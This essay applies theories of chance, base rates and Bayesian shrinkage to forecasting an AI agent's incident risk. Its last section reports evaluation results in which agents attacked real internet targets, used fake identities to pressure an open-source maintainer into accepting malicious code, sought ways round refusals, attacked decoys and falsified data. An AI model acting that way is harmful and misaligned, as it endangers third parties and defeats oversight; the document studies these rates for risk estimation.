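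The objection matters when a forecaster reasons from an incident back to its cause. After an incident, an investigator might say there is a 70% probability that a disabled network filter was involved. This probability can be a credence or a frequency among past incidents, but it can't be a tendency of the incident to have had that cause. The objection doesn't affect forward-looking claims, such as claims about S's propensity to cause an incident within a year.

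### What a known chance makes irrelevant

Under the Principal Principle, if we know the chance of an outcome, our credence in that outcome should equal the chance, whatever other admissible evidence we have. Evidence is admissible if it bears on the outcome only through the outcome's chance. According to Lewis, the admissible evidence just before a coin toss includes the results of all earlier tosses of that coin and others like it, and every detail of the coin's structure and surroundings. It also includes hypothetical knowledge about chance, such as that any coin with a certain structure would be fair.

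News about later chances is often inadmissible. In the labyrinth, someone who learns at eleven o'clock that the chance of reaching the centre will have fallen to 26% by half past has learned that the first turns will go badly. In the case of S, if a customer already plans to store passwords where S can read them, the plan is admissible because it is part of the conditions on the day of release. A reliable prediction that the customer will actually do so in March would be inadmissible if it contained more information than the existing conditions and their chances could provide.

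A known chance makes past frequencies irrelevant, but forecasters rarely know the chance. The person in Lewis's example who stayed certain of a 50% chance after 86 heads in 100 tosses needed extraordinary confidence. That record is about 1.5 trillion times as probable if the chance of heads is 90% as if it is 50%. Someone who started with a one-in-a-million credence that the chance was 90%, and otherwise thought the coin fair, should end up almost certain that the chance is 90%.

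The principle also explains why frequencies are evidence about chances in the first place. Let *F* be an observed frequency and *h* a possible chance. Combining the principle with Bayes' theorem gives

$$\text{new credence in } h \;\propto\; \text{old credence in } h \times \text{chance of } F \text{ if the chance is } h$$

Credence moves towards chances near the observed frequency *F*, because *F* is most probable when *h* is close to it. More trials move it further. A casino can start from the symmetry of a roulette wheel, and a physicist can start from a theory of the atom. The forecaster has no comparable theory of S, so she has to estimate its chance largely from frequencies, which are prone to errors from small samples and mixed classes.

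### Chances that depend on the whole pattern of events

In 1980 Lewis wanted chances to depend only on what actually happens in the world, but he thought this could not work. By 1994 he had found a way. He compared all the systems of laws that might describe the world's history, past and future. A system is better for being simpler, covering more, and fitting better, meaning that it gives the actual history a higher probability. The chances are the probabilities in the system that best balances these virtues.

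On this account, frequencies help determine the chances, but the two can differ. Suppose people toss symmetrical coins a billion times over all of history, and 50.003% of the tosses land heads. A system that gives every such coin a 50% chance of heads fits this record almost as well as one that gives them a 50.003% chance, and it is simpler because it treats both sides alike. The chance of heads would therefore be 50%, even though the frequency is 50.003%.

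Hoefer keeps the idea of a best system but doesn't require chances to follow from laws of nature, so coins, diseases and trains can have chances too. He says there has perhaps never been a roulette wheel with 43 slots, but if someone built one, the chance of the ball landing in any given slot would be 1/43. The wheel would be symmetrical, and small differences in the spin, the throw and the vibrations of the table would scatter the results, as they do on every other wheel.

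On his account, not every frequency is an objective chance. His 09:37 train has a chance of arriving within three minutes of its scheduled time if its arrivals look random and their distribution is stable, or changes in some regular way, over the years. If the train is nearly always late on Fridays and on time on Mondays, and the pattern also keeps shifting in other ways, there is an overall frequency but probably no objective chance. The 15% among earlier agents may likewise be only a frequency. If incident rates vary erratically from one generation of agents to the next, the records don't show a stable chance that S could share.

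One case can also have several chances, depending on how we describe it. Hoefer imagines a stable rate of breast cancer among women of 39, and different stable rates among those who have and have not breast-fed. He regards all three as objective. If we know only a woman's age, we can use the first. If we also know the other two rates and which group she belongs to, we have evidence about her case beyond the first rate, so that rate no longer fixes our credence. This is a form of Reichenbach's preference for narrower classes, but it requires stable rates instead of reliable statistics.

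Hoefer also disagrees with Lewis about time. Lewis held that once a coin has landed heads, its chance of heads is 1. For Hoefer, the chance is still one half, because the chance belongs to a type of set-up, and someone who hasn't heard the result should still bet accordingly. Similarly, even if the past and the laws of nature fix how a coin will land, knowledge of all those facts would be inadmissible, and people who lack it can still use the chance. His set-ups include a coin-flipping machine controlled by pseudo-random numbers, which a computer produces by a fixed rule. On this view, S could have a chance of an incident even if its software worked the same way.

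If chances depend on the pattern of actual events, as pattern accounts hold, the two can't differ completely. Suppose every coin toss in history landed heads. Someone who believes in propensities can say that each coin was fair and the results were bad luck. A pattern account would normally have to say that the chance of heads was close to 1. Ismael thinks accounts of this kind tie chance too closely to actual events, because it is part of the logic of chance that any finite set of results could diverge from it. But she also thinks chance can't be a wholly separate fact. If it were, we should be able to imagine a coin that landed heads and still has some chance of having landed tails, and she thinks we can't. She proposes instead to define single-case chances in terms of general probabilities.

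Pattern accounts can also conflict with the Principal Principle. On the crudest pattern account, a coin's chance of heads is its frequency of heads over its lifetime. Suppose we learn that a coin tossed only four times in its life has a 50% chance of heads. Under the Principal Principle, our credence in four heads should be 1/16. But four heads would make the chance 100%, which contradicts what we learned, so our credence should be zero. Ned Hall proposed a revised principle, which Lewis accepted, that uses the chance of an outcome given that the theory of chance is true. Here that is the chance of four heads given that exactly two of the four tosses land heads, which is zero. Ismael has argued that such revisions are unnecessary. The dispute hardly matters for forecasting, because one outcome makes almost no difference to a pattern that covers all of history.

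### Chances, frequencies and conditionalization

Whichever account of chance is right, a forecaster may want her credences to follow known frequencies, known chances and the rule of conditionalization. Williamson, the objective Bayesian, argues that she can't always satisfy all three. One difficulty arises in the Malmö example and also affects the ordinary rule of using the narrowest reference class. Suppose the forecaster knows that 15% of agents have incidents, and she learns from a reliable source that a certain combination of features raises the rate and that S lacks part of it. The rate among agents without the full combination must then be below 15%, so her credence that S will have an incident should fall, though she can't say how far.

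Nearly every system lacks some combination of features that would make it more dangerous, so anyone could use this argument against any base rate. A Bayesian would answer that the forecaster should average over all the narrower classes S might belong to, weighted by her credences. That is consistent, but the result depends on her initial credences, which the base rate was supposed to constrain.

Christian Wallmann and Williamson found a related problem for the Principal Principle. Suppose we know that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, and have a credence of 30%, based on weak evidence, that a certain patient's cancer will return. Let *a* be our credence that both will happen. Our credence that neither will happen is then

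$$1 - a - (0.7 - a) - (0.3 - a) = a$$

If we learn that the two statements are either both true or both false, the two possibilities are equally probable, and our credence in rain must fall to 50%. Wallmann and Williamson think we should be allowed to stay above 50%, because a known chance should count for more than weak evidence about something unrelated.

A Bayesian can fairly reply that the news is inadmissible because it links rain to something other than its chance, so the principle no longer applies. And if the evidence about the patient was too weak to support a credence as low as 30%, the mistake was holding that credence. Someone who had started at 50% for the cancer, and thought it independent of the rain, would have kept her 70% for rain after hearing the news.

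Williamson prefers to give up conditionalization as a general rule. On his view each body of evidence has its own credence function, so the requirements for different bodies of evidence can't contradict each other. But this is close to Kyburg's approach, and it is open to Levi's complaint that a person's prices for the same bet may change in a direction she could have predicted.

### A chance that no frequency could reveal

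A frequentist can accept that chances and frequencies differ and still ask what use a chance is if no frequency could reveal it. Suppose S's chance of an incident is 2%, but every record of S, its components and similar systems would be just as probable if the chance were 30%. By Bayes' theorem, those records don't change the forecaster's credences in the two chances, so her forecast is the same whichever one is true. Kyburg saw no use for a chance belonging to S alone, and in this situation it is hard to disagree with him.

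Hoefer goes further and calls propensities "epistemologically hopeless". If a coin lands heads 86 times in 100 tosses, we would like to conclude that its propensity to land heads probably isn't 50%, because a coin with a 50% propensity would have only a tiny propensity to produce that record. But this argument works only if events with tiny propensities seldom happen, and the evidence for that would again have to come from frequencies. Lewis avoids the circle by treating the Principal Principle as part of having reasonable credences. Hoefer thinks believers in propensities need to explain why credences should follow them, and that none has been able to.

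Evidence about an outcome's chance can come from frequencies of other outcomes, so the frequentist reply goes too far if it allows only frequencies of the outcome itself. We can know the chances on a wheel with 43 slots without records from that wheel, because other wheels supply the evidence. Similarly, an engineer could learn something about S from failure rates for network filters before any agent like S has had an incident. Ismael also holds that beliefs about chance need evidence and that the link between chance and frequency supplies it, but that link can be indirect, through general probabilities for other systems of the same kind.

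The fact that S's chance may differ from the base rate doesn't support an analyst's estimate of 2%, because a colleague who thought S unusually dangerous could use the same fact to defend 30%. To choose between the two estimates, a forecaster needs evidence that would be more probable if one were right than if the other were, and she needs to know how often such evidence turns up in each case.

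## Combining a base rate with evidence about the case

A forecaster who has both a base rate and evidence about S doesn't have to discard either. Bayes' theorem combines them, most simply in the form of odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose that S, in some of its tests, searched files for passwords its task didn't require. Suppose also that this behaviour is five times as likely in an agent that will cause an incident as in one that won't. Starting from the 15% base rate, the forecaster multiplies the odds by five:

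$$\frac{0.15}{0.85} \times 5 = 0.88 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{0.88}{1 + 0.88} \approx 47\%$$

If half of the agents that will cause an incident search for passwords, and a tenth of the others do, the likelihood ratio is five. With a base rate of 15%, 150 of 1,000 agents will cause an incident, and 75 of them search for passwords. So do 85 of the 850 that won't cause one. The probability that an agent that searches for passwords will cause an incident is therefore 75 out of 160, or 47%. With a base rate of 1%, the same evidence would raise the probability to only about 5%.

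The statistician Bradley Efron describes doing this calculation for a friend in *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (2010). She knew from a sonogram that she was expecting twin boys, and asked how probable it was that they were identical. Her doctor had said that a third of twins are identical, so the odds started at 1 to 2. Identical twins are always the same sex, and fraternal twins are the same sex half the time, so twin boys are twice as probable if the twins are identical. This doubles the odds to 1 to 1, so Efron answered 50%.

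The likelihood ratio for the twins came from biology. For S, it would have to come from the test reports of earlier agents or from someone's judgment about how dangerous agents behave. Only six earlier agents had incidents. If three of those six had searched for passwords, the 95% interval for the underlying share would run from 12% to 88%, so the ratio could be far from five. The forecaster also needs to know how often safe agents search for passwords. If they do so as often as dangerous ones, the ratio is 1 and the behaviour should not change her estimate.

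### Counting each fact once

S has open network access, and so did four of the six earlier agents with incidents and eight of the 34 without. The likelihood ratio for network access is therefore (4/6) ÷ (8/34), or about 2.8. If we start from the 15% base rate for all agents and multiply the odds by this ratio, we get 33%, which is the rate among networked agents. Moving to the narrower class is therefore equivalent to updating on the feature that defines it. A forecaster who starts from 33% and then updates on network access gets 59%, because she has counted network access twice.

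The error is harder to spot when the evidence is only correlated with the class. Suppose six earlier agents searched for passwords, three of them had incidents, and all six had open network access. Across all 40 agents, the ratio for password searches is (3/6) ÷ (3/34), or 5.7, which raises the probability of an incident from 15% to 50%. Among networked agents alone, the ratio is (3/4) ÷ (3/8), or 2, which raises the probability from 33% to 50%. Both calculations are correct, but combining the 33% with the ratio of 5.7 gives 74%, which is wrong because the base rate and the ratio come from different classes.

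Averaging a base rate with an analyst's overall estimate can also count the base rate twice. If she had the 15% base rate in mind when she settled on 2%, her estimate already takes it into account.

### When the case has its own record

Often the evidence about a system is itself a count. Suppose that earlier agents, on average, take some forbidden action in 1% of supervised trials, and a new agent does so in *f* of its *n* trials. Let *m* be the class average and let *k* be the strength of the prior, meaning the number of trials that the class average is worth. The estimate for the new agent is

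$$\frac{km + f}{k + n}$$

With *m* = 1% and *k* = 50, the forecaster reasons as if she had already watched this agent for 50 trials and seen half a failure. One failure in 10 trials then gives an estimate of 1.5/60, or 2.5%. Twelve failures in 200 trials give 12.5/250, or 5%. The first agent has the worse record, 10% against 6%, but gets the lower estimate because ten trials are weak evidence. An agent's own record has a weight of *n*/(*k* + *n*), which is one sixth for the first agent and four fifths for the second.

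The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if the forecaster's credences about the agent's true failure rate *p* have the shape of a beta distribution:

$$p^{\,km-1}(1-p)^{\,k(1-m)-1}$$

Each failure multiplies this by *p* and each success by 1 − *p*, so the exponents increase by *f* and *n* − *f* and the functional form stays the same. The formula above is the mean of the resulting distribution. It assumes that the trials are independent and that the class average and the agent's own record concern the same kind of trial. For example, the formula can't combine a rate of 15% per year with a count of failures per test.

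Two equal base rates can deserve different weight, depending on how many cases they come from. Efron says in his *Rejoinder* to comments on his paper that we would feel differently about the twins if the doctor's figure of one third had come from just three earlier sets, two of them fraternal.

### How varied the class is

The value of *k* depends on more than the size of the class. Insurers worked on the other factors early in the twentieth century, because a machine shop that buys accident cover for its workers belongs to the class of machine shops but also has its own accident record. In *The Theory of Experience Rating*, Whitney asks how to balance the two. A shop with a bad record has probably been unlucky if machine shops are all about equally dangerous, but it is probably more dangerous than most if they differ widely.

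In the beta model, if *V* is the variance of the members' true rates, then

$$k = \frac{m(1-m)}{V} - 1$$

Whitney's simplest version gives almost the same weights. The table keeps the class average at 1% and changes only how much the members differ.

| Standard deviation of true rates | *k* | Estimate after 1 in 10 | Estimate after 12 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 2,474 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
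| 1.4 points | 50 | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| 3 points | 10 | 5.5% | 5.8% |

We can't observe the true rates, but we can estimate their spread by removing the variation due to chance from the spread of the observed rates. Suppose many earlier agents each went through 200 trials, and their observed failure rates have a standard deviation of 1.56 percentage points. If every agent had a true rate of 1%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.70 points. Variances add, so the true rates have a variance of about 1.56² − 0.70². Their standard deviation is therefore about 1.4 points, and *k* is about 50.

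Estimating how much members' chances differ, and what *k* should be, requires more than one trial per member. The forecaster's 40 agents have only one first-year outcome each, so she can't estimate either from their records.

Efron illustrates the method with baseball. Early in the 1970 season, 18 players had each batted 45 times, with an average success rate of .265. The statistician Carl Morris predicted their averages for the rest of the season by moving each player's figure most of the way toward .265, using a weight estimated from the spread among the 18. The weights in Efron's table imply that the group average counted as much as roughly 170 of a player's own turns at bat. The total squared error of these predictions was less than a third of that from using each player's own early average.

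Charles Stein and Willard James had already proved that with four or more such averages, and under standard assumptions about the errors, shrinking them in this way always lowers the expected total squared error. But the estimate for a particular player may not improve. Roberto Clemente had hit .400, the method predicted .294, and he went on to hit .346, so shrinking left him about as badly predicted as before. Fans already knew that he was much better than most of the other players, but the method didn't use that knowledge. Efron calls this the Clemente problem, and it should worry a customer judging one system more than a regulator judging dozens.

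### Several classes at once

A hierarchical model uses all the candidate reference classes, whereas selection rules require the forecaster to pick one. It treats each developer's failure rate as a draw from an industry-wide distribution, and each agent's rate as a draw from a distribution for its developer. The weight given to each level depends on how much data it has and how much its members differ.

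Here is a rough version by hand. Suppose the industry average is 1% with *k* = 50, and earlier agents from S's developer failed in 12 of 200 trials. As before, the estimate for that developer is 5%. Now suppose the developer's agents resemble one another enough that this 5% is worth 40 trials, and S has failed once in 10. The estimate for S is

$$\frac{40 \times 0.05 + 1}{40 + 10} = 6\%$$

The weights are 20% on S's own record, 64% on the developer's and 16% on the industry's. A forecaster who ignored the developer's record would have estimated 2.5% from the same failure in 10 trials. A full model would fit all the levels together, so that no trial counts twice and the uncertainty about the developer's 5% carries through to the estimate for S.

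So an extra class no longer has to displace the old one, and one more incident changes the estimate gradually, whereas under Kyburg's rules it could halve an upper limit. But someone still has to decide which cases go into the model and how to group them. *Experience Rating and Credibility*, a paper on insurance, argues that rating a customer by its own record is meaningful only in light of the portfolio it belongs to, which can be mixed, such as all drivers with cars of similar horsepower. The model can measure how mixed that portfolio is, but it can't determine whether lorries belong in it.

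Even with a great deal of data, the results can depend on which measurements are analysed together. Efron describes a study that compared the brains of six dyslexic children and six others at 15,443 points. When all the points were analysed together, 198 showed a significant difference. When he split the data into the front and back halves of the brain and analysed each separately, he found 281 significant points in the front and none in the back. The dividing line was arbitrary, and he doesn't claim to know which analysis is correct.

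*On The Problem of Relevance in Statistical Inference* (2020) proposes building a separate prior for each case from the cases most relevant to it. Two cases with the same test score of 4.49 then get different estimates, whereas a single prior for the whole pool would give them the same one. This method handles differences along a recorded variable. If S's training method is new, no other cases are close to S on that variable.

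### A case that may not belong to the class

A forecaster may doubt that S belongs with the earlier agents at all. She can put that doubt into the calculation as a mixture. Suppose she has 90% credence that S is like them, with a 15% chance of an incident, and 10% credence that it is a different kind of system, for which she would put the chance at 60%. Her overall credence is

$$(0.9 \times 0.15) + (0.1 \times 0.60) = 19.5\%$$

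Evidence can now change her forecast by changing which kind of system she thinks S is. Suppose S solves its test tasks in a way that no earlier agent did, and that it is six times as likely to do so if it is a different kind of system. Her odds that S is a different kind then rise from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%. If the evidence bears on incidents only through the kind of system S is, her credence in an incident rises to 33%, although both rates she started with are unchanged.

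When a harm is rare, a forecaster's doubt about whether the case belongs to the reference class can affect her estimate more than the base rate does. If the rate in the class is 1 in 10,000, and she has 10% credence that the case lies outside it, where the chance would be 5%, her estimate is about 0.51%, or roughly fifty times the base rate. Halving the base rate would hardly change this, so more years of clean records for the class would help her little unless they also made it more plausible that the new case belongs there.

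With enough cases, forecasters can estimate the proportions in a mixture from the data. Efron describes a study of 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 without. Each gene got a score for how much its activity differed between the two groups. If no gene had anything to do with the disease, about eight scores would have been above 3, but 49 were, so roughly one in six of those 49 genes is probably a false alarm. If only ten had scored above 3, the share of false alarms would have been 81%, and a gene with the same score would probably have been unrelated to the disease.

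There is no such group of similar cases for S. The forecaster could get a rough base rate for the 10% from how often past systems that looked new turned out to behave unlike their predecessors. The 60% is harder to base on past cases because it is her guess about a kind of system that nobody has seen.

### An informal procedure

Efron calls what we learn from other cases "indirect evidence," and using it doesn't always require a model. Kass (2010), in *Comment*, a response to Efron's paper, thinks such evidence is crucial to good statistics but is sometimes better used informally. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report that became a well-known 1979 paper, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had already set out five steps for doing this, meant for experts who rely on intuition. Their example is a publisher's sales forecast.

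1. Choose a reference class whose outcomes are known or can be estimated. Hardcover novels in general provide plenty of data but vary a lot. The author's own books are the closest match, but the new one may sell more or less than any of them. Books on the same topic may be the best compromise.
2. Estimate the average and the spread in that class. Here the average is 4,000 copies.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from what is distinctive about this book. The expert says 12,000.
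4. Estimate how well such intuitions predict outcomes, as a correlation between 0 and 1. An expert without records can ask how often he would correctly say which of two manuscripts will sell more. If the answer is 80%, a crude figure for the correlation is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.
5. Move the intuitive estimate toward the class average by that factor: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

The last step has the same form as Morris's predictions for the batters, except that a person judges the weight.

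Kahneman and Tversky designed the correction for forecasts that are as extreme as the impressions behind them. An editor who finds a manuscript more impressive than 95% of those he has read tends to predict sales in the top 5%, as if sales were perfectly correlated with his impressions. An expert might object that corrected forecasts will almost never predict a runaway success. Kahneman and Tversky reply that he can correctly predict a few runaway successes only by also predicting them for many books that turn out not to be.

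Intuitive predictions that correlate only moderately with outcomes do little to narrow the range of likely outcomes. Under standard assumptions, the range for one book is √(1 − ρ²) times the range for its class, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. With a correlation of 0.4, the book's range is 92% as wide as the range for its class.

Applying the procedure mechanically to S, with the analyst's estimate of 2%, a base rate of 15% and a correlation of 0.6, gives 7.2%. But a probability differs from a quantity such as a sales figure, and the analyst may already have moved her estimate toward the base rate. For quantities, Kahneman and Tversky test for such a correction by asking the expert what share of the class would have impressed him more and what share will exceed his prediction. If the two shares are about equal, he hasn't yet made any correction. They state that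 nobody had evaluated the procedure systematically.

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes Kahneman's experience with a team that was writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making in Israel in 1976, in a passage reprinted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*. After about a year, Kahneman asked everyone to write down how long a complete draft would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He also thought this team was slightly below average in resources and potential. The team set the forecast aside and carried on, and it finished about eight years later.

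Kahneman and Lovallo call the first kind of forecast the inside view and the second the outside view. (EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* warns that people also use the terms for other contrasts, such as relying on one's own reasoning versus taking account of what others have concluded.)

The story supports replacement more than correction. If the team's intuitive estimate is two years and the average for teams that finished is eight and a half, the five steps with a correlation of 0.5 give five and a quarter years, less time than any team the expert could remember had taken. An estimate of at least seven years requires a correlation below about 0.23. The expert had in effect told them that the correlation was low, since he knew of nothing that made them better than the other teams. The procedure also doesn't account for the 40% of teams that never finished, which a forecaster would have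 to report separately. The evidence is limited to a single project, which its leader chose to write about, and one person's memory of other teams. It shows that people can overlook a base rate that one of them already knows, but not how much weight such a rate deserves in general.

### A prior that rests on no frequency

Kyburg accepted Bayes' theorem where the prior is itself a known frequency, as in the disease example. *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning* (Kyburg 1993) gives an example in which one of two urns is chosen with equal chance and a ball is drawn from it. The first urn holds one white and one black ball, and the second holds one white and two black. If the ball is black, the probability that it came from the first urn is 3/7, and Kyburg says he knows of nobody who disagrees.

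Kyburg objects to priors that aren't based on evidence. Suppose the forecaster had no records from which to estimate *k*, and chose *m* = 1% and *k* = 50 because they seemed sensible. Before the first trial, she would already be 99.9% sure that the new agent's failure rate is below 10%, with no evidence to support that confidence. Kyburg says that a subjective prior has consequences but "cannot be corrected by criticism or further evidence", whereas an ordinary claim about frequencies can turn out to be false. He adds in *Knowledge and Uncertainty* (2013) that a small difference in some subjective probabilities can produce a very large difference in others.

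One response is to fix the prior by a rule. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, observe that there is little agreement on how a Bayesian should choose a prior, and propose treating every possible world that fits what we know as equally probable. This rule takes the choice away from the individual and reproduces the preference for narrower reference classes. But no frequency supports the assumption that the worlds are equally probable, so the rule doesn't answer Kyburg's objection. The result may also depend on the vocabulary used to describe a set of objects, because each possible world is one way of applying that vocabulary to them.

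Bayesians have a better reply when they have data on earlier agents. If *m* and *k* come from the failure rates of many such agents, the prior describes a real population and can be tested against further records. The objection then applies only to the judgment that the new agent belongs with the earlier ones, which Kyburg's method also requires.

When records are scarce, Bayesians often point out that evidence will eventually bring forecasters with different priors together, but this can take a long time. Suppose two forecasters both start from 1%, one with *k* = 50 and the other with *k* = 2,474. After 12 failures in 200 trials, they estimate the risk at 5.0% and 1.4%. After 120 in 2,000, they estimate it at 5.9% and 3.2%. Kyburg objects that he and his friend have to agree on what to do now. He adds that for any fixed body of evidence, we can find two priors, neither extreme, that will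 still give very different probabilities after updating on it.

The philosopher Colin Howson, whom Kyburg is answering, argued that every other method is subjective too. Kyburg partly agrees. Leonard Savage had shown that choosing how strict to make a statistical test between two simple hypotheses amounts to choosing a prior, and Kyburg's own results depend on the level at which a person accepts statements. He would still say that an interval for a frequency, unlike a prior, can be mistaken. But a forecaster with *k* = 2,474 should have given 12 or more failures in 200 trials a probability below 1 in 100,000. Most statisticians would take that as a reason to reconsider the prior, whatever a strict subjectivist says.

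Kyburg describes a compromise, which is to apply Bayes' theorem to a range of priors. If we know only that each urn has at least a 20% chance, then after a black ball is drawn, the probability of the first urn is between 16% and 75%. For S, combining the interval for all 40 agents, [.06, .30], with a likelihood ratio of five gives a probability between 24% and 68%. This method uses the evidence without assuming an exact base rate, although the likelihood ratio should be given a range too.

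Kyburg and Teng (2013) tried to settle the matter in *Choosing Among Interpretations of Probability* with a computer betting game. Before each toss of a coin of unknown bias, the computer set a random price for a ticket paying $1 on heads. A Bayesian player started with a flat prior (*m* = 50%, *k* = 2) and bought or sold according to its current estimate. The other player used a 90% confidence interval and bet only when the price fell outside it. Each could bet on at most half the tosses. In games of three tosses, averaged over five biases, the Bayesian player earned 29 cents per permitted bet and the interval player earned 7 cents. In games of 20 tosses, the interval player earned 39 cents and the Bayesian player earned 32.

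Much of the interval player's lead came from the rules. The Bayesian had to bet on the last tosses at any price, while the interval player could wait for prices that were clearly wrong. When both could bet on all 20 tosses, the Bayesian earned 30 cents and the interval player 21, because the interval player kept declining bets. A Bayesian who could also wait for a good price might well have done better in the longer games. In the shortest games, which gave the least evidence, betting on a prior that was not based on any frequency earned more than abstaining.

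## Estimating the risk of one AI system from tests and predecessors

To estimate an AI system's risk, we have to decide what counts as one trial, which is less obvious than it is for a coin toss. A trial could be a single answer. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, each with some chance of being harmful. A trial could also be a whole episode, in which an agent like S produces hundreds of outputs while working on a task and has some chance of taking an unauthorised action. The forecaster wants to know the risk over a year of episodes, during which customers come and go and change what they ask for.

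### From one episode to a year

Suppose S has the same chance *p* of an incident in every episode, no episode affects another, and customers run *N* episodes in a year. The chance of at least one incident in the year is then

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

| Chance per episode | Clean record in 600 tests | Incident within 1,000 episodes | Incident within 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 55% | 63% | over 99.9% |
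| 1 in 10,000 | 94% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

If S had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an incident in each episode, it would probably pass all 600 tests and then almost certainly cause at least one incident in a busy year.

If S will run 100,000 episodes in the year, the analyst's 2% corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 5 million per episode. The 15% base rate corresponds to 1 in 615,000, and the 50% in the bottom row of the forecaster's table to 1 in 144,000. S would have a clean record in 600 tests more than 99.5% of the time at any of these rates, so the tests give the analyst almost no reason to prefer one figure to another. By the 3/*n* rule, she would need about 15 million clean episodes for the tests alone to count against every figure above 2%. She may still be right, but she needs other evidence to support her estimate.

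Tests can provide more evidence if they are harder than ordinary use. If each test is 1,000 times as likely to provoke an incident as a customer's episode, the 600 tests count for as much as 600,000 episodes. S would then pass them all about 89% of the time if its yearly risk were 2%, 38% of the time if it were 15%, and under 2% of the time if it were 50%. Passing would be useful evidence, but its strength depends on the factor of 1,000, which somebody has to estimate.

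The base rate also depends on how much each agent was used, which the forecaster's table doesn't include. If the earlier agents ran about 5,000 episodes each in their first year and S runs 100,000, its yearly risk is about 96%, even if it is exactly as safe per episode as they were on average.

The formula also assumes that we know *p*. Suppose that, before seeing any tests, the forecaster has credence one half that S can't cause an incident and one half that its chance of causing one is 1 in 10,000 per episode. The average chance is 1 in 20,000, and putting that into the formula gives a yearly risk of 99%. The right answer is about 50%, because she has credence one half that S will never cause an incident, however many episodes it runs.

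### One incident, ten runs or nineteen actions

Real incidents raise the same question of what to count. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had an incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise, run 122 times with seven models, in which agents were supposed to break into a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, an agent also acted against real people or organisations on the internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

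We could report this as 10 bad runs in 122 (8%), as 19 actions, or as a single event, which is how the AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page reports it. AISI says most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, so they provide less information than 122 independent trials would.

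Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). The other two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). If the ten bad runs had fallen at random among these 78, Mythos 5 would have had nine or more of them less than 2% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the models differ, though weaker than the calculation suggests, because one bad run could make the next more likely. Comparing 17 actions with two exaggerates the difference, because it counts repeated actions by the same agent separately.

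The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs in total. If AISI divided the runs evenly, each model had about nine, and a model with a 28% chance of misbehaving per run would still complete nine runs without misbehaving about one time in twenty. The runs therefore provide very little evidence about how often any one of these models would misbehave.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible by the permitted route. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. A customer who keeps the filters on and gives agents tasks that can be done needs a frequency from a different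 reference class.

The choice of denominator can make an event look almost impossible. After earlier incidents in which its Claude models reached real systems during tests, Anthropic scanned a large group of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe, a rate of less than one in two million. But all four happened in tests built by one outside partner, where the models had been told they were in a simulation but were connected to the internet by mistake. To forecast what Claude would do the next time someone makes that mistake, we would need to know how many of the transcripts had the same fault.

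### A predecessor's frequency and the system's own

AISI then built a test around incidents of this kind. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave three OpenAI models difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be open by accident. Other language models simulated everything the agents touched, so no real project was at risk. The researchers ran each of the 100 scenarios five times, again with the filters off.

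GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, tried to deliver malicious code to an open-source project in 29.2% of its runs, and its predecessor Sol did so in 6.3% (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). The older GPT-5.5, which was tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Souly and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds because some runs hit their time limit while the agent was still trying to open a fake account.

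If we treat the results as 500 independent runs, the 95% interval for Astra is 25% to 33%. If repeated runs of a scenario always gave the same result, as S's repeated tests might, the effective sample size would be only 100, and the interval would be 21% to 39%. On that cautious assumption, Sol's interval is 3% to 13%, still well below Astra's. A forecaster who had used Sol's frequency to predict Astra's on these scenarios would have underestimated it by a factor of more than four.

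On other tests her estimate would have been too high. The lower three rows of this table come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document that OpenAI published when it released the model.

| Behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or a refusal of access | 64% | 19% |
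| Attacked a planted decoy during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task (Apollo Research) | 36% | 0.17% |

In both the decoy test and AISI's, the agent has a hacking task that it will probably fail, and the testers watch whether it attacks something outside the task. Yet Astra looks much better than Sol in the decoy test and much worse in AISI's. The off-limits targets were two nearby services in the decoy test and strangers on the internet in AISI's, and perhaps Astra's training covered the first kind of boundary better than the second. OpenAI says that it built no training tasks to match the decoy test, although its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere. It also warns that a rate of zero on the decoy test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary.

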